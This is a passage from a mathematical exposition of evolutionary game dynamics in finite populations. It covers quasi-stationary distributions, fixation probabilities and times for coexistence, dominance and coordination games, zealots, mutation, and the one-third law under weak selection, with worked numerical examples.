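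The size of the scatter around x* follows from the balance between the two terms, since diffusion spreads the population out and selection pulls it back. For the Moran process with w = 1, Zhou and Qian find a variance of

(bc − ad)/[N(a − b − c + d)²].

In the example, the variance of the share of A is 3/(4N), so the standard deviation is 8.7 percentage points for N = 100 and 0.87 points for N = 10,000. A boundary is almost six standard deviations from x* in the smaller population and 58 in the larger one.

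The diffusion approximation becomes unreliable over such distances. The chance of a long climb depends on the product of many ratios U/D, so its exponent contains the logarithm of each ratio. The diffusion equation replaces this logarithm with 2(U − D)/(U + D), which is almost the same near x*, where U and D are close, but too small near the boundaries. These errors add up over the climb. In the example with N = 1,000, they make the exponential factor for how often the population comes near a boundary about 25 times too large. In coordination games, the approximation can even be wrong about which strategy is favoured in the long run. Zhou and Qian also examined an alternative diffusion equation that gives the correct long-run exponent but misrepresents the random movements over short periods.

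### Which limit comes first

The replicator equation predicts permanent coexistence and the Markov chain predicts certain loss, and both are right. They describe different limits.

If N grows while the period of time is held fixed, the population follows the replicator equation ever more closely over that period. If the period is then lengthened, the share of A approaches x* and stays there. If instead N is held fixed while time grows, the population loses a strategy with probability 1, however large N is. The order of the limits matters because, as Zhou and Qian explain, the replicator equation is guaranteed to approximate the population only over finite periods. For any N, the approximation fails over a long enough period, and in coexistence games the length required grows exponentially with N.

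Ficici and Pollack's steady average of hawks applies in the first limit, and the absorbing states of their Markov chain apply in the second. Real populations have a finite size and a finite history, so they reach neither limit. What an observer would find depends on how long the observation lasts compared with the lifetime of the mixture.

### The quasi-stationary distribution

While both strategies survive, the population can have a stable statistical pattern. Imagine very many populations of the same kind, and after each step discard those that have lost a strategy. After a long time the proportions among the survivors stop changing, and these proportions are the quasi-stationary distribution. Faure and Schreiber (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, give the general definition. For a birth-and-death chain, let α_i be the probability of having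 i A players and let Q be the table of step probabilities between mixed states only. Then

αQ = λα,

where λ is the probability that a population drawn from α is still mixed after the next step. The shape stays the same while the number of survivors shrinks by the factor λ. The average remaining lifetime is 1/(1 − λ) steps.

If every population has N = 4 players and starts with two A players, 1/12 of the populations have lost a strategy after two steps. Among the rest, 29.5 per cent have one A player, 40.9 per cent have two and 29.5 per cent have three. With further steps, these shares of the populations that are still mixed settle at 30.7, 38.6 and 30.7 per cent. From then on, 10.2 per cent of the remaining mixed populations lose a strategy at each step, so a mixture lasts another 9.8 steps on average.

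Zhou and Qian use a simpler substitute. They remove the two absorbing states, keep the other step probabilities unchanged and calculate the ordinary stationary distribution over the remaining states. The probability of state i divided by that of state i − 1 is then U_(i−1)/D_i. For N = 4, each mixed state has probability one third. This distribution puts too much weight on the states next to the boundaries because it ignores the populations lost there. In a coexistence game with many players, the population is so rarely near a boundary that the two distributions are almost the same.

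Simulations can also show whether selection maintains a mixture before one strategy disappears. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) pools the runs that have not reached an absorbing state and looks for interior peaks in the resulting distribution. Its populations are networks of overlapping groups, so they are not well mixed, but the same method can be used for well-mixed populations.

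Faure and Schreiber proved, under general conditions, that as the population grows, quasi-stationary distributions concentrate on the interior attractors of the deterministic model and the expected time to absorption from these distributions grows exponentially. A large population therefore spends its time near x*, the interior attractor of the replicator equation, before it loses a strategy. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020) finds similar long-lived states when two opposing populations play each other, including cases where the payoffs vary periodically.

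An observer sees the quasi-stationary distribution only if the population settles into it well before absorption. Neutral drift does not meet this condition. The quasi-stationary distribution of the neutral Moran process is flat, with every mixture equally likely. But the effect of the starting mixture takes about N²/4 steps to fade, and one strategy then disappears after only another N²/2 steps on average. For N = 100 these are 2,500 and 5,000 steps. A single neutral mutant disappears at its first change with probability 1/2, so most such mutants vanish, and the flat distribution describes only the few cases in which both strategies survive for a long time.

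### A mixture with a nearly certain winner

In *Fixation in large populations* (2014), Chalub and Souza used the quasi-stationary distribution to reconcile the two models of coexistence. Their 2026 paper, *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, applies a stricter test. If a population settles near x* and its later course doesn't depend on where it started, its probability φ of ending with A alone should be almost the same for all starting mixtures around x*, so a graph of φ has a plateau. They count an interior equilibrium as compatible with the finite model only if this plateau stays strictly between 0 and 1 as N grows. In their analysis, selection becomes weaker in larger populations, but slowly enough that wN still goes to infinity.

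Among two-player coexistence games, the plateau stays strictly between 0 and 1 only when x* = 1/2. If x* is below 1/2, the plateau falls to 0 and B almost surely fixes. If x* is above 1/2, it rises to 1. Reaching the nearer boundary takes fewer steps against weaker selection, and a small advantage of this kind becomes overwhelming when compounded over many steps.

A slight change to the example shows this. Let b = 1.9 and c = 2.1, which moves x* to 0.45, and use the Fermi process with w = 0.2. For N = 100, A eventually takes over with probability 0.13 if it starts with 20 players, 0.15 with 45 and 0.16 with 70, so the starting point hardly matters, as expected on a plateau. For N = 500, the probability that A takes over from a starting share of 45 per cent is about 1 in 18,000. The replicator equation predicts a mixture of 45 per cent A for both population sizes.

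An arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can also destroy the exact balance at x* = 1/2. Chalub and Souza found that rounding errors are enough. For a symmetric four-player game, their direct calculations in two programming languages gave a takeover probability approaching 0, although the true value is exactly 1/2. An interior equilibrium away from 1/2 can pass the test if individuals interact in larger groups. Groups of three are enough for any x* between 1/3 and 2/3, but the required group size grows without limit as x* approaches 0 or 1.

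The test concerns which strategy eventually takes over, so a game can fail it even if its mixture lasts a very long time. Chalub and Souza suggest that the quasi-stationary distribution may be irrelevant in games that fail, because absorption may come before the population settles. They calculated that, for N = 100, mixtures last longest when x* is near 1/2, as expected, since the shorter climb to a boundary determines the lifetime. This does not make a mixture at 0.45 short-lived. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring found that fixation takes exponentially long in large populations for coexistence games generally, with no exception for x* away from 1/2. Chalub and Souza's suggestion is more plausible when x* is close to a boundary or wN is only moderately large.

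### Individuals who never change

So far, both boundaries have been absorbing. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, studied populations with zealots, individuals who never change strategy but whom others can copy. In their games, as in the example with payoffs 1 and 2, a player's payoff depends only on whether its opponent uses the same strategy. The other individuals copy a strategy at a rate proportional to its payoff.

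Suppose that all zealots use A and make up a share z of an infinite population. When B is very rare, a B player earns about 2 and an A player about 1. Only the share 1 − z of players can change strategy, so A players switch to B at a rate proportional to 2(1 − z), while B players switch to A at a rate proportional to 1. B therefore dies out if 2(1 − z) < 1, that is, if zealots make up more than half of the population. If players instead earn 2 for matching and 1 otherwise, the game is one of coordination, and Kitching and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of only 7.2 per cent for A to win from every starting point.

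In a finite population, a single zealot who always plays A ensures that A eventually takes over. If everyone else plays B, someone can still copy the zealot, so that state is no longer absorbing. The only absorbing state left is the one where everyone plays A, since nobody remains to copy B from. By the proof that absorption is certain, the population reaches this state from every starting point. With few zealots in a coexistence game, however, the population first fluctuates around a mixture for a long time.

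Kitching and colleagues described that period by computing quasi-stationary distributions. They tracked the probability of each state over time and continually redistributed the probability lost to absorption among the mixed states, in proportion to their current probabilities. As the share of zealots grows, the distribution's peak moves towards the absorbing state. In games with N = 100, the peak reached the last state before absorption at almost the same share of zealots that ends coexistence in the infinite model.

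### What mutation changes

Mutation removes the remaining absorbing state. If offspring sometimes switch strategy, a population of only B players can produce an A player, and vice versa. Every state can then be reached from every other, so the chain has a true stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each state without discarding any lost populations. For a birth-and-death chain, the ratio of the probability of state i to that of state i − 1 is again U_(i−1)/D_i, now with the boundaries included.

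Mixtures can be rare in a true stationary distribution. In the first example with N = 4, if one offspring in a hundred switches strategy, the population has only one strategy about 92 per cent of the time, because mixtures disappear quickly and the next mutant takes a long time to appear. In a large population playing the same game, mixtures last so long that the population is almost always mixed.

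*Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* extends the Fokker-Planck equation to mutation and to any number of strategies. The diffusion term again vanishes as 1/N, and the infinite limit is the replicator-mutator equation, which adds mutation to selection. With a fixed mutation rate, the order of the limits no longer matters for a two-strategy coexistence game, since both orders lead to a mixture. It still matters for a coordination game if mutation is rare. An infinite population stays on the side of the invasion barrier where it started, but a finite one eventually crosses in both directions, and its starting point no longer affects which strategy is common most of the time.

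## How long does a takeover take, and in which games is it fast?

Most single mutants disappear within a few generations, so the average time until either strategy has taken over the population mostly reflects these quick extinctions. Successful takeovers usually last much longer on average. Both averages depend on the game, and they determine whether an observer could expect to see the outcome that a fixation probability describes.

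### Two averages

Let t_i be the average number of steps until either strategy has taken over, starting with i players of A. This is the unconditional fixation time. Each step costs one unit of time and leads to i + 1, to i − 1 or nowhere, so

t_i = 1 + U_i t_(i+1) + D_i t_(i−1) + (1 − U_i − D_i)t_i, with t_0 = t_N = 0.

The conditional fixation time, τ_i, is the average over only those histories in which A takes over. Such histories make up a share φ_i of all histories that start at i, so the equation for τ_i weights each state by its chance of success:

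φ_iτ_i = φ_i + U_i φ_(i+1)τ_(i+1) + D_i φ_(i−1)τ_(i−1) + (1 − U_i − D_i)φ_iτ_i.

Both equations can be solved in the same way as the one for φ_i. For a single A player, write τ for τ_1 and π_n for the product q_1q_2⋯q_n. The formula that Antal and Scheuring derived then becomes

τ = Σ φ_n(1 − φ_n)/(ρ_A π_n U_n), with the sum running from n = 1 to N − 1.

Each term is the average number of steps that a successful takeover spends with exactly n players of A. Under neutrality every term equals N, so τ = N(N − 1). If a generation is N steps, a successful neutral mutant spends an average of one generation at each number of copies and takes N − 1 generations to fix. The unconditional time is only N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)). For N = 100, the conditional time is 9,900 steps and the unconditional time is about 518.

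In the running example with N = 100 and w = 1, a single tit-for-tat player takes over with probability 0.042. On average, the population returns to a single strategy after about 290 steps, but a successful takeover by tit-for-tat takes about 2,230 steps, or 22 generations. That is less than a quarter of the time a neutral takeover takes, although selection opposes tit-for-tat until it has eight players.

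### Why both strategies take equally long

A single defector among 99 tit-for-tat players takes over with a probability of about 10^(−20). When it succeeds, the takeover takes 2,230 steps on average, the same as when a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of 99 defectors. Antal and Scheuring proved that these two average times are equal for every two-strategy game and every population size, and they explained the equality by reversing paths.

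Any path that starts with one A player and ends with N goes up from each state i to i + 1 once more than it comes back down. Its probability is therefore U_1U_2⋯U_(N−1), multiplied by U_iD_(i+1) for each extra round trip between i and i + 1 and by the probability of no change for each step in which nothing happens.

If we remove the final step to N, run the rest backwards from N − 1 to 1, and add a step from 1 to 0, we get a takeover of the same length by a single B player. A round trip still contains one step up and one step down when reversed, so those factors stay the same. Only the first product changes, to D_1D_2⋯D_(N−1).

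With N = 3, for instance, the path 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 has probability U_1U_2 × U_1D_2, and the reversed path 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 has probability D_1D_2 × U_1D_2. Reversing any takeover path by A multiplies its probability by the same factor, ρ_B/ρ_A. Takeovers by B may therefore be much rarer than takeovers by A, but the proportions of short and long takeovers are the same for both.

The argument thus covers the whole distribution of times as well as the average. *A symmetry of fixation times in evolutionary dynamics* (Taylor, Iwasa and Nowak, 2006) independently reached this stronger result and showed that it fails for the Wright-Fisher process under strong selection and when there are several mutants at the start. For example, two advantageous mutants generally take over faster than two disadvantageous ones. The unconditional times, measured until either strategy wins, can also differ. For N = 3 in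 the running example, a successful takeover takes an average of 5.76 steps for either strategy, but the average unconditional time is 4.11 steps from a single tit-for-tat player and 4.09 from a single defector.

In *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs*, Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo (2026) credit Maruyama and Kimura with first observing such a symmetry in the 1970s. For mutants of constant fitness in populations where offspring replace only neighbours, Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues found that the symmetry fails on every network except the ring and the complete network, which is the well-mixed population.

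This result matters for comparing ρ_A with ρ_B because, without it, two strategies could have equal fixation probabilities while one took over much more slowly. Comparing the probabilities alone would then be misleading about their relative success. Antal and Scheuring consider equal times necessary to conclude that a population with ρ_A = ρ_B is found equally often in either pure state. That seems too strict if mutants are extremely rare, because the population then spends almost all its time waiting for the next mutant. But the duration of takeovers matters when they occupy a noticeable share of the time.

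### How the time grows with the population

The table shows how τ grows with N in the Moran process when the payoffs and w are fixed. The exponent γ is positive and depends on the game.

| Kind of game | Steps | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | N(N − 1) | about N |
| Dominance | order N ln N | order ln N |
| Coordination | order N ln N | order ln N |
| Coexistence | order √N exp(γN) | order exp(γN)/√N |

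Under dominance, a favoured mutant that survives its first generations multiplies exponentially, so it needs a number of generations proportional to ln N to become common. The losing strategy then shrinks exponentially and needs another such period to disappear. In steps, the slow parts are the beginning and the end, because a change requires one individual of each kind and one kind is scarce. For w = 1 and A dominant, Antal and Scheuring obtain

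τ ≈ [a/(a − c) + d/(b − d)] N ln N,

where the power of N and the logarithm are reliable but the factor in brackets is an approximation. If A has constant relative fitness r, the factor is (r + 1)/(r − 1), which falls to 1 as r grows. Even a mutant that does all the reproducing therefore needs about N ln N steps, since it must wait for the last few residents to die. By the symmetry result, a dominated strategy that takes over against the odds is just as quick.

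In a coordination game, a successful mutant must first increase against selection. Mutants that linger below the invasion barrier are usually lost, so those that succeed get past it quickly. Near the barrier, selection is weak, and the population has to drift across a region about √N players wide. This takes about N steps, fewer than the N ln N steps the population spends where one strategy is rare. Antal and Scheuring conclude that when tit-for-tat replaces defection, it does so fast.

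In a coexistence game, selection keeps returning the population to x*, so the population spends nearly all of a takeover near x*, where the product π_n in the denominator of the formula for τ is smallest. The factor √N reflects the width of the region around x* that the population occupies, and the exponential factor reflects how rarely it reaches a boundary by chance.

### A coexistence game in numbers

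Let a = 1, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, with w = 1. In a large population where a fraction x of players are A, an A player earns f(x) = 4 − 3x and a B player earns g(x) = 1 + 2x, so the two earn the same at x* = 0.6. A lone A player earns about four times as much as a B player, and its chance of surviving while A is rare is 1 − d/b = 3/4.

If it survives, the population settles near 60 per cent A. To end with A alone, the number of A players must then rise from 0.6N to N against selection. The difficulty of this climb depends on the product of the ratios g/f along the way, and its logarithm per individual is an integral:

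γ = ∫ ln[(1 + 2x)/(4 − 3x)] dx from 0.6 to 1 = 0.3806 − 0.1782 = 0.2024.

The corresponding integral for the path down to 0, with f and g exchanged, is 0.4029. In a large population, this path is so much less likely than the path to all A that nearly every mixture ends with A alone. A single A player's chance of taking over is therefore almost the same as its chance of surviving the first few generations.

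| N | ρ_A | τ in steps | τ in generations | neutral τ in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.734 | 1.27 million | about 25,000 | 2,450 |
| 100 | 0.742 | 43 billion | about 430 million | 9,900 |

Doubling the population from 50 to 100 multiplies the time by about 34,000. The exponential factor alone, exp(0.2024 × 50), would give an increase of 25,000 times, and including the prefactor √N raises this prediction to 35,000. The fixation probability for N = 100 is 74 times the neutral value, so by that measure selection strongly favours A. Yet for almost all of those 430 million generations, about 40 per cent of the population uses B.

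A single B player in a population of 99 A players takes over with a probability of about 1.5 in a billion, and a successful takeover again takes 43 billion steps on average. The average time is the same even though this takeover is harder, because the population spends most of that time as a mixture of A and B players before a brief final shift to all B. How long the mixture lasts is almost unrelated to which type eventually takes over.

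The literature uses the term "conditional fixation time" in more than one way here. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, calculated the rates at which a long-lived mixture is lost to each boundary and gave the name to the reciprocal of each rate. Their two times can differ enormously, without contradicting the symmetry result, because a rare outcome has a low rate even if it takes no longer when it happens. For selection that is fairly weak but still much stronger than 1/N, they found that the two times grow as

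The expression is √N exp[wN(a − c)²/(2(b + c − a − d))] for A and √N exp[wN(b − d)²/(2(b + c − a − d))] for B.

In this game the exponents are 0.4wN and 0.9wN. The shorter time, with exponent 0.4wN, determines how long the mixture lasts. This exponent is proportional to w, the strength of the game's effect on reproduction, so the mixture's lifetime falls exponentially as w decreases.

### Borderline games and small populations

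Games in which either a = c or b = d lie between coexistence, dominance and coordination. The repeated game from the running example is one of them if it lasts only two rounds, which gives a = c = 6, b = 1 and d = 2. A single defector among tit-for-tat players then earns nearly the same as they do. While there are at most about √N defectors, chance outweighs selection, and drifting out of this range takes about √N generations. Antal and Scheuring accordingly find that τ grows as N^(3/2) steps in all such games.

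Their summary table also lists fixation probabilities for these games, but several entries conflict with the paper's own derivations. For a = c and b < d, the table lists ρ_A as falling only as 1/√N, which would make tit-for-tat a fairly successful invader in the two-round game. The derivation gives an exponentially small ρ_A and a ρ_B that falls as 1/√N. This makes sense because the defector starts where the strategies are nearly neutral and has to drift to about √N copies before selection helps it. For a = c and b > d, the table lists ρ_A as exponentially small, but the derivation gives 1 − d/b, as under ordinary dominance. Exchanging the names of the strategies gives the two remaining cases. If b = d and a < c, ρ_B approaches 1 − a/c and ρ_A is exponentially small. If b = d and a > c, ρ_A falls as 1/√N and ρ_B is exponentially small.

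Close to these borderlines, the growth laws may hold only for very large populations. If a is 2.9 instead of 1 in the worked coexistence example, x* moves to 0.97 and γ falls to about 0.00055, so the exponential factor increases by a factor of e for about every 1,800 individuals added to the population. Antal and Scheuring found that in such games a takeover in a small population can be faster than under neutrality. They also found the reverse among dominance games. With a = 5, b = 2, d = 1 and c just below 5, A dominates, but its takeover can take longer than a neutral mutant's until the population is large enough.

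To look for rules that hold at every size, they evaluated the exact formula for about 50,000 random payoff matrices at each population size from 2 to 100. Three regularities had no exceptions, and they stated them as conjectures:

1. In a coordination game, a takeover never takes longer than N(N − 1) steps.
2. If both ρ_A and ρ_B exceed 1/N, a takeover takes at least N(N − 1) steps.
3. If a single mutant of either kind earns less than the residents, a takeover takes at most N(N − 1) steps.

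The first conjecture uses the classification for infinite populations, while the third uses the payoffs that players receive in a population of size N, with self-interaction excluded. The running example with N = 3 satisfies both conditions, and its 5.76 steps are just below the neutral value of 6. The random search makes the conjectures plausible but doesn't prove them, and it rarely samples games very close to a borderline.

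### Weak selection

Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculated how a small w changes the neutral times. Write the payoff difference as h_i = h_0 + si, with the same slope s = (a − b − c + d)/(N − 1) as before and an intercept h_0 that is close to b − d in a large population. For the Moran process they obtained

t_1 ≈ N H_(N−1) + w h_0 (N/2)(N + 1 − 2H_N),

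τ ≈ N(N − 1) − w s N²(N − 1)(N − 2)/36,

where H_n is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. To this order, the unconditional time depends only on the intercept and the conditional time only on the slope. The Fermi process has the same dependence, but its neutral times are twice as long because individuals with equal payoffs copy each other only half the time.

The unconditional time depends on h_0 because nearly all single mutants are lost while they are rare, and an initial advantage delays that loss. The conditional time does not depend on h_0 because of the symmetry result. Exchanging the names A and B leaves the slope unchanged but turns the intercept into −h_0 − sN. By symmetry, a successful takeover must take the same time under either naming. This holds for every game only if the coefficient of h_0 is zero.

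To first order, an advantage that is the same at every mixture therefore does not change how long a takeover lasts. In the donation game the slope is zero, so under very weak selection a successful cooperator needs as many steps to take over as a neutral mutant, even though it succeeds less often. In the running example the slope is positive, and with N = 100 and w = 0.001 the formula gives 9,437 steps for tit-for-tat, about 5 per cent less than the neutral time.

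If the slope is negative, selection slows takeovers down. This can happen even when A dominates, provided that b − d > a − c > 0, so that A's advantage shrinks as A spreads. A's average advantage doesn't affect the time to this order, and the rest of the game pulls the population towards the middle, as a coexistence game does. The slowing disappears when selection is strong, in agreement with the N ln N law. Altrock and Traulsen found that their approximation is accurate only for w up to about 1/N, and in their coexistence example the true times quickly rose above it.

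### The spread around the average

A particular mixture may end much earlier or later than the average of 430 million generations. Traulsen and Hauert warn that fixation times usually vary widely, particularly in coexistence games. In *When the mean is not enough*, Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015) calculated the full distributions of fixation times for a coexistence game, a coordination game and a Prisoner's Dilemma, each with N = 100 and ten initial mutants, and checked the results against a million simulated runs per game. The distributions were broad and skewed, with long tails of slow takeovers, so the mean described a typical case poorly.

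Their method uses a theorem attributed to Karlin and McGregor. If steps occur at random times, the duration of a successful takeover by a single mutant has the same distribution as the sum of N − 1 independent, exponentially distributed waiting times. Their rates come from the eigenvalues of the table of transition rates between mixed states. In the neutral Moran process, the average waits are N²/2, N²/6, N²/12 and so on. The first accounts for about half the total, so adding the waits averages out little of the variation, and the standard deviation of the takeover time is about 54 per cent of its mean.

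In a coexistence game with a large population, one wait is far longer than all the others, so the takeover time is almost exponentially distributed. This agrees with the constant rate of loss from the quasi-stationary distribution. In the worked example with N = 50 and a mean takeover time of about 25,000 generations, one in ten successful takeovers finishes within about 2,700 generations, and one in ten takes more than 58,000.

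Simulation is a poor way to find these distributions. Ashcroft and colleagues point out that in coexistence games each run can take exponentially long, while in coordination games and the Prisoner's Dilemma successful runs are too rare to give a good sample. The number of operations in their exact calculation grows as N³.

### When the strategies are themselves mixed

In Hawk-Dove, an individual may play hawk with some probability instead of always or never. A uniform population, in which everyone plays hawk half the time, produces the same encounters as one with equal numbers of pure hawks and pure doves, so the infinite model cannot determine which of the two will evolve. Simulations by Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998) did not always end in the uniform population, contrary to a common view that chance in finite populations favours it.

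*Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) explained the discrepancy. Let p* be the value of the resource divided by the cost of a fight. When hawk is played with frequency p*, hawk and dove earn the same, and playing hawk with probability p* is the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. Two strategies that both play hawk less often than p* form a dominance game, which the more hawkish one wins. Two strategies on opposite sides of p* form a coexistence game, because each earns more than the other when the other is common. Such a pair persists for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

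When there are three strategies and two of them lie on the same side of p*, selection first brings the population to a mixture in which all three have equal payoffs. Chance then slowly shifts the population between such mixtures until one of the two strategies on the same side is lost, which takes a number of generations proportional to N. The remaining two strategies lie on opposite sides of p* and persist together. If the three strategies are hawk, dove and p* itself, p* may take over, but it may also disappear and leave only hawks and doves. Nunn and colleagues show that the probability that p* takes over depends on the starting mixture and does not approach 1 as the population grows.

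They also give a time proportional to N for two strategies on the same side of p* when no third strategy is present. This estimate is looser than the results for dominance games, which imply order ln N generations for two fixed strategies, or order √N if one of them is exactly p*.

An opposite-side pair lasts longer when both members are farther from p*. For the copying rule in this model, the formula from Assaf and Mobilia gives an exponent of about Ne²/4, where e is the distance from p* to the closer of the two hawk probabilities. With N = 2,000 and p* = 1/2, the exponent for pure hawks and pure doves is 125, so their mixture is practically permanent. If one type plays hawk 45 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent, the exponent is only 1.25, and selection barely prolongs the mixture.

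## When does selection favour a single cooperator's takeover?

At w = 1, a single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.042, so it fails about 23 times out of 24. A neutral mutant in the same population fails 99 times out of 100. Nowak and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition: selection favours A replacing B if

ρ_A > 1/N.

### Why the neutral value is the benchmark

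The game's effect on a mutant's probability of taking over is the difference between that probability and 1/N, its value under chance alone in a population of size N. Requiring a probability above one half would confuse selection with population size, because chance alone gives a mutant a probability of one half in a population of two and one in a million in a population of a million. Most clearly advantageous mutants would also fail that standard, because bad luck can remove any mutant, however good its strategy. Even a mutant with a permanent 10 per cent advantage in fitness disappears in ten cases out of eleven.

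The benchmark also applies to how often A replaces B over longer periods. If each newborn has a small probability u of being an A mutant, a population of N defectors (B) produces an average of uN mutants per generation. A fraction ρ_A of them take over, so A replaces B at the rate uNρ_A. For a neutral mutant this rate is u, whatever the population size, so Nρ_A is the ratio of A's replacement rate to a neutral mutant's. For tit-for-tat with N = 100, this ratio is 4.2.

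The criterion is still in general use. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, apply it to populations on networks. In their description, payoffs are a small disturbance added to neutral drift, and the test is whether this raises or lowers the probability of fixation. Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, set a stricter condition, under which selection favours cooperation only if the fixation probability of cooperators is above the neutral value and that of defectors is below it.

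Under Nowak and colleagues' definition, selection can favour A's takeover even if it opposes A at the start, as it does with tit-for-tat. The definition combines the effects of selection for and against the mutant at each stage of its spread. When selection is weak, we can work out how much each stage contributes.

### The weight of each stage

The general formula for ρ_A contains long products of the ratios q_i, which are hard to compare with 1/N. When w is small, the products turn into sums. Each ratio is then approximately 1 − w h_i, and if terms in w² and higher powers are dropped,

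q_1q_2⋯q_m ≈ 1 − w(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_m).

The denominator of ρ_A is 1 plus these products for m = 1 to N − 1. It therefore equals N minus w times

h_1 + (h_1 + h_2) + (h_1 + h_2 + h_3) + … + (h_1 + … + h_(N−1)).

The payoff difference h_1 appears in all N − 1 of these groups, h_2 appears in N − 2 of them, and h_i appears in N − i. The denominator is thus N − w Σ(N − i)h_i, and to first order in w its reciprocal is

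ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) Σ(N − i)h_i, with the sum running from i = 1 to N − 1.

Under weak selection, A's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value if this sum is positive. The sum weights each payoff difference by the number of B players still present, so the earliest stage of an invasion counts most and the last stage counts least.

In the running example with N = 3, the payoff differences are −3 and 5.5, with weights 2 and 1. The weighted sum is −0.5, so selection opposes tit-for-tat. With N = 4, the differences are −2.33, 3.33 and 9, with weights 3, 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 8.67, so selection favours tit-for-tat.

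The formula gives the sign of the effect more reliably than its size. For N = 4 and w = 0.01 it gives 0.2554, and the exact value is 0.2543. At w = 0.1 it gives 0.304 and the exact value is 0.262, because with payoffs as large as 30, even w = 0.1 is not weak selection.

### The condition on the payoffs

Multiplying each payoff's coefficient in h_i by N − i and adding up the results over all mixed states turns the sum into a condition on the game.

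| Payoff | Coefficient in h_i, times N − 1 | Sum after weighting by N − i |
|---|---|---|
| a | i − 1 | (N − 2) × N(N − 1)/6 |
| b | N − i | (2N − 1) × N(N − 1)/6 |
| c | −i | −(N + 1) × N(N − 1)/6 |
| d | −(N − i − 1) | −(2N − 4) × N(N − 1)/6 |

The common factor N(N − 1)/6 is positive and doesn't affect the sign. Sufficiently weak selection therefore raises ρ_A above the neutral value whenever this inequality holds:

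a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

This is the condition that Nowak and colleagues published, and it holds for every population size. For N = 2 it reduces to b > c, because in a mixed population of two the A player can only meet the B player. If N is large, the terms without N become negligible, which leaves

a + 2b > c + 2d.

In the running example the two sides are 48 and 34. Rearranged, the inequality is a − c > 2(d − b). In a coordination game, a − c is A's advantage over B against an A player, and d − b is its disadvantage against a B player, so the advantage has to be more than twice the disadvantage. Since x* = (d − b)/[(a − c) + (d − b)], this is the same as

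x* < 1/3.

In a large population under weak selection, a single A player is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over if the invasion barrier is below one third. Theorists call this the one-third law. In the infinite-population model, any barrier above zero stops a single A player from taking over.

A "large" population here is one in which N is large enough for the terms without N to be negligible, but wN is still small. The law can fail when selection is stronger, and *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that results from this limit do not carry over in general. The choice of copying rule matters less, since *Universality of weak selection* (2010) notes that the law holds for a very wide class of population-genetic processes.

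### Where the third comes from

The threshold of 1/3 comes from averaging the shares i/N with weights N − i, which gives (N + 1)/(3N) and approaches 1/3 as N grows. Because h_i changes by the same amount with each additional A player, its weighted average equals its value at the average number of A players. The exact condition for any N is therefore that A earns more than B when (N + 1)/3 individuals use A. For N = 100, that is between 33 and 34 players, far above the eight that tit-for-tat needs.

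Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explained the weights by counting what happens during an invasion attempt, which begins with one mutant and ends when either type has disappeared. In the neutral Moran process, an attempt spends N/j steps on average with exactly j mutants. Most of these steps change nothing, particularly at the beginning, when one resident usually replaces another. The number of mutants changes with probability 2j(N − j)/N² per step, so the average number of steps that change it while there are j mutants is

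(N/j) × 2j(N − j)/N² = 2(N − j)/N.

Only these steps affect the outcome, and their number is proportional to N − j. Weak selection alters the counts too little to change the result to first order.

Ohtsuki and colleagues then counted the encounters in each state and weighted them by these numbers. An A player meets A and B players in the ratio N − 2 to 2N − 1, and a B player meets them in the ratio N + 1 to 2N − 4. These four terms are the coefficients of a, b, c and d in the exact condition, so the condition compares the average payoffs of the two strategies over an invasion attempt. In a large population both ratios are close to 1 to 2, so invaders and residents both meet residents about twice as often as they meet invaders.

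The small cases of the running example can be interpreted in this way. With N = 3, five out of six opponents of a tit-for-tat player are defectors, while four out of six opponents of a defector are tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat therefore averages (30 + 5 × 9)/6 = 12.5, and defection averages (4 × 14 + 2 × 10)/6 = 12.67. With N = 4, the proportions are seven out of nine and five out of nine, so tit-for-tat averages 13.67 and defection averages 12.22. This agrees with the exact calculations at w = 1, in which tit-for-tat's fixation probability was below the neutral value for N = 3 (0.304 against 0.333) and above it for N = 4 (0.259 against 0.25).

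The average share of A is one third because it includes the attempts that fail, most of which end early, half of them at the first change. Among only the neutral mutants that take over, the steps that change the population are spread symmetrically around an even mixture, so the average share of A is one half.

Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2018), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, prove the one-third law by tracing family lines back in time, and three lines are enough to show where the third comes from. Suppose an A player and a B player compete for a place, and the strategy of a third individual, their opponent, determines their payoffs. Each pair of lines is equally likely to be the first to meet in a common ancestor. While the competitors' lines remain separate, the opponent's line spends on average a third of the time joined to the A player's line, a third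 joined to the B player's line and a third on its own. The opponent uses A when its line is joined to the A player's and B when it is joined to the B player's. When its line is on its own, it almost certainly uses B, because nearly everybody did at the start, so the opponent is an A player one time in three.

The law also simplifies experiments. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that measuring ρ_A directly would mean repeating an invasion about as many times as there are individuals in the population. Setting up one large population with a third of its members using A and measuring which strategy does better is much easier. In the related economic concept of p-dominance, A is p-dominant if it is the better choice for anyone who believes the opponent will play A with probability above p. In these terms, weak selection favours the takeover of a 1/3-dominant strategy.

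### Unconditional cooperation

The criterion is not so lenient that every kind of cooperation passes it. In the one-shot donation game, where a cooperator pays k to give the other player v,

h_i = −k − v/(N − 1)

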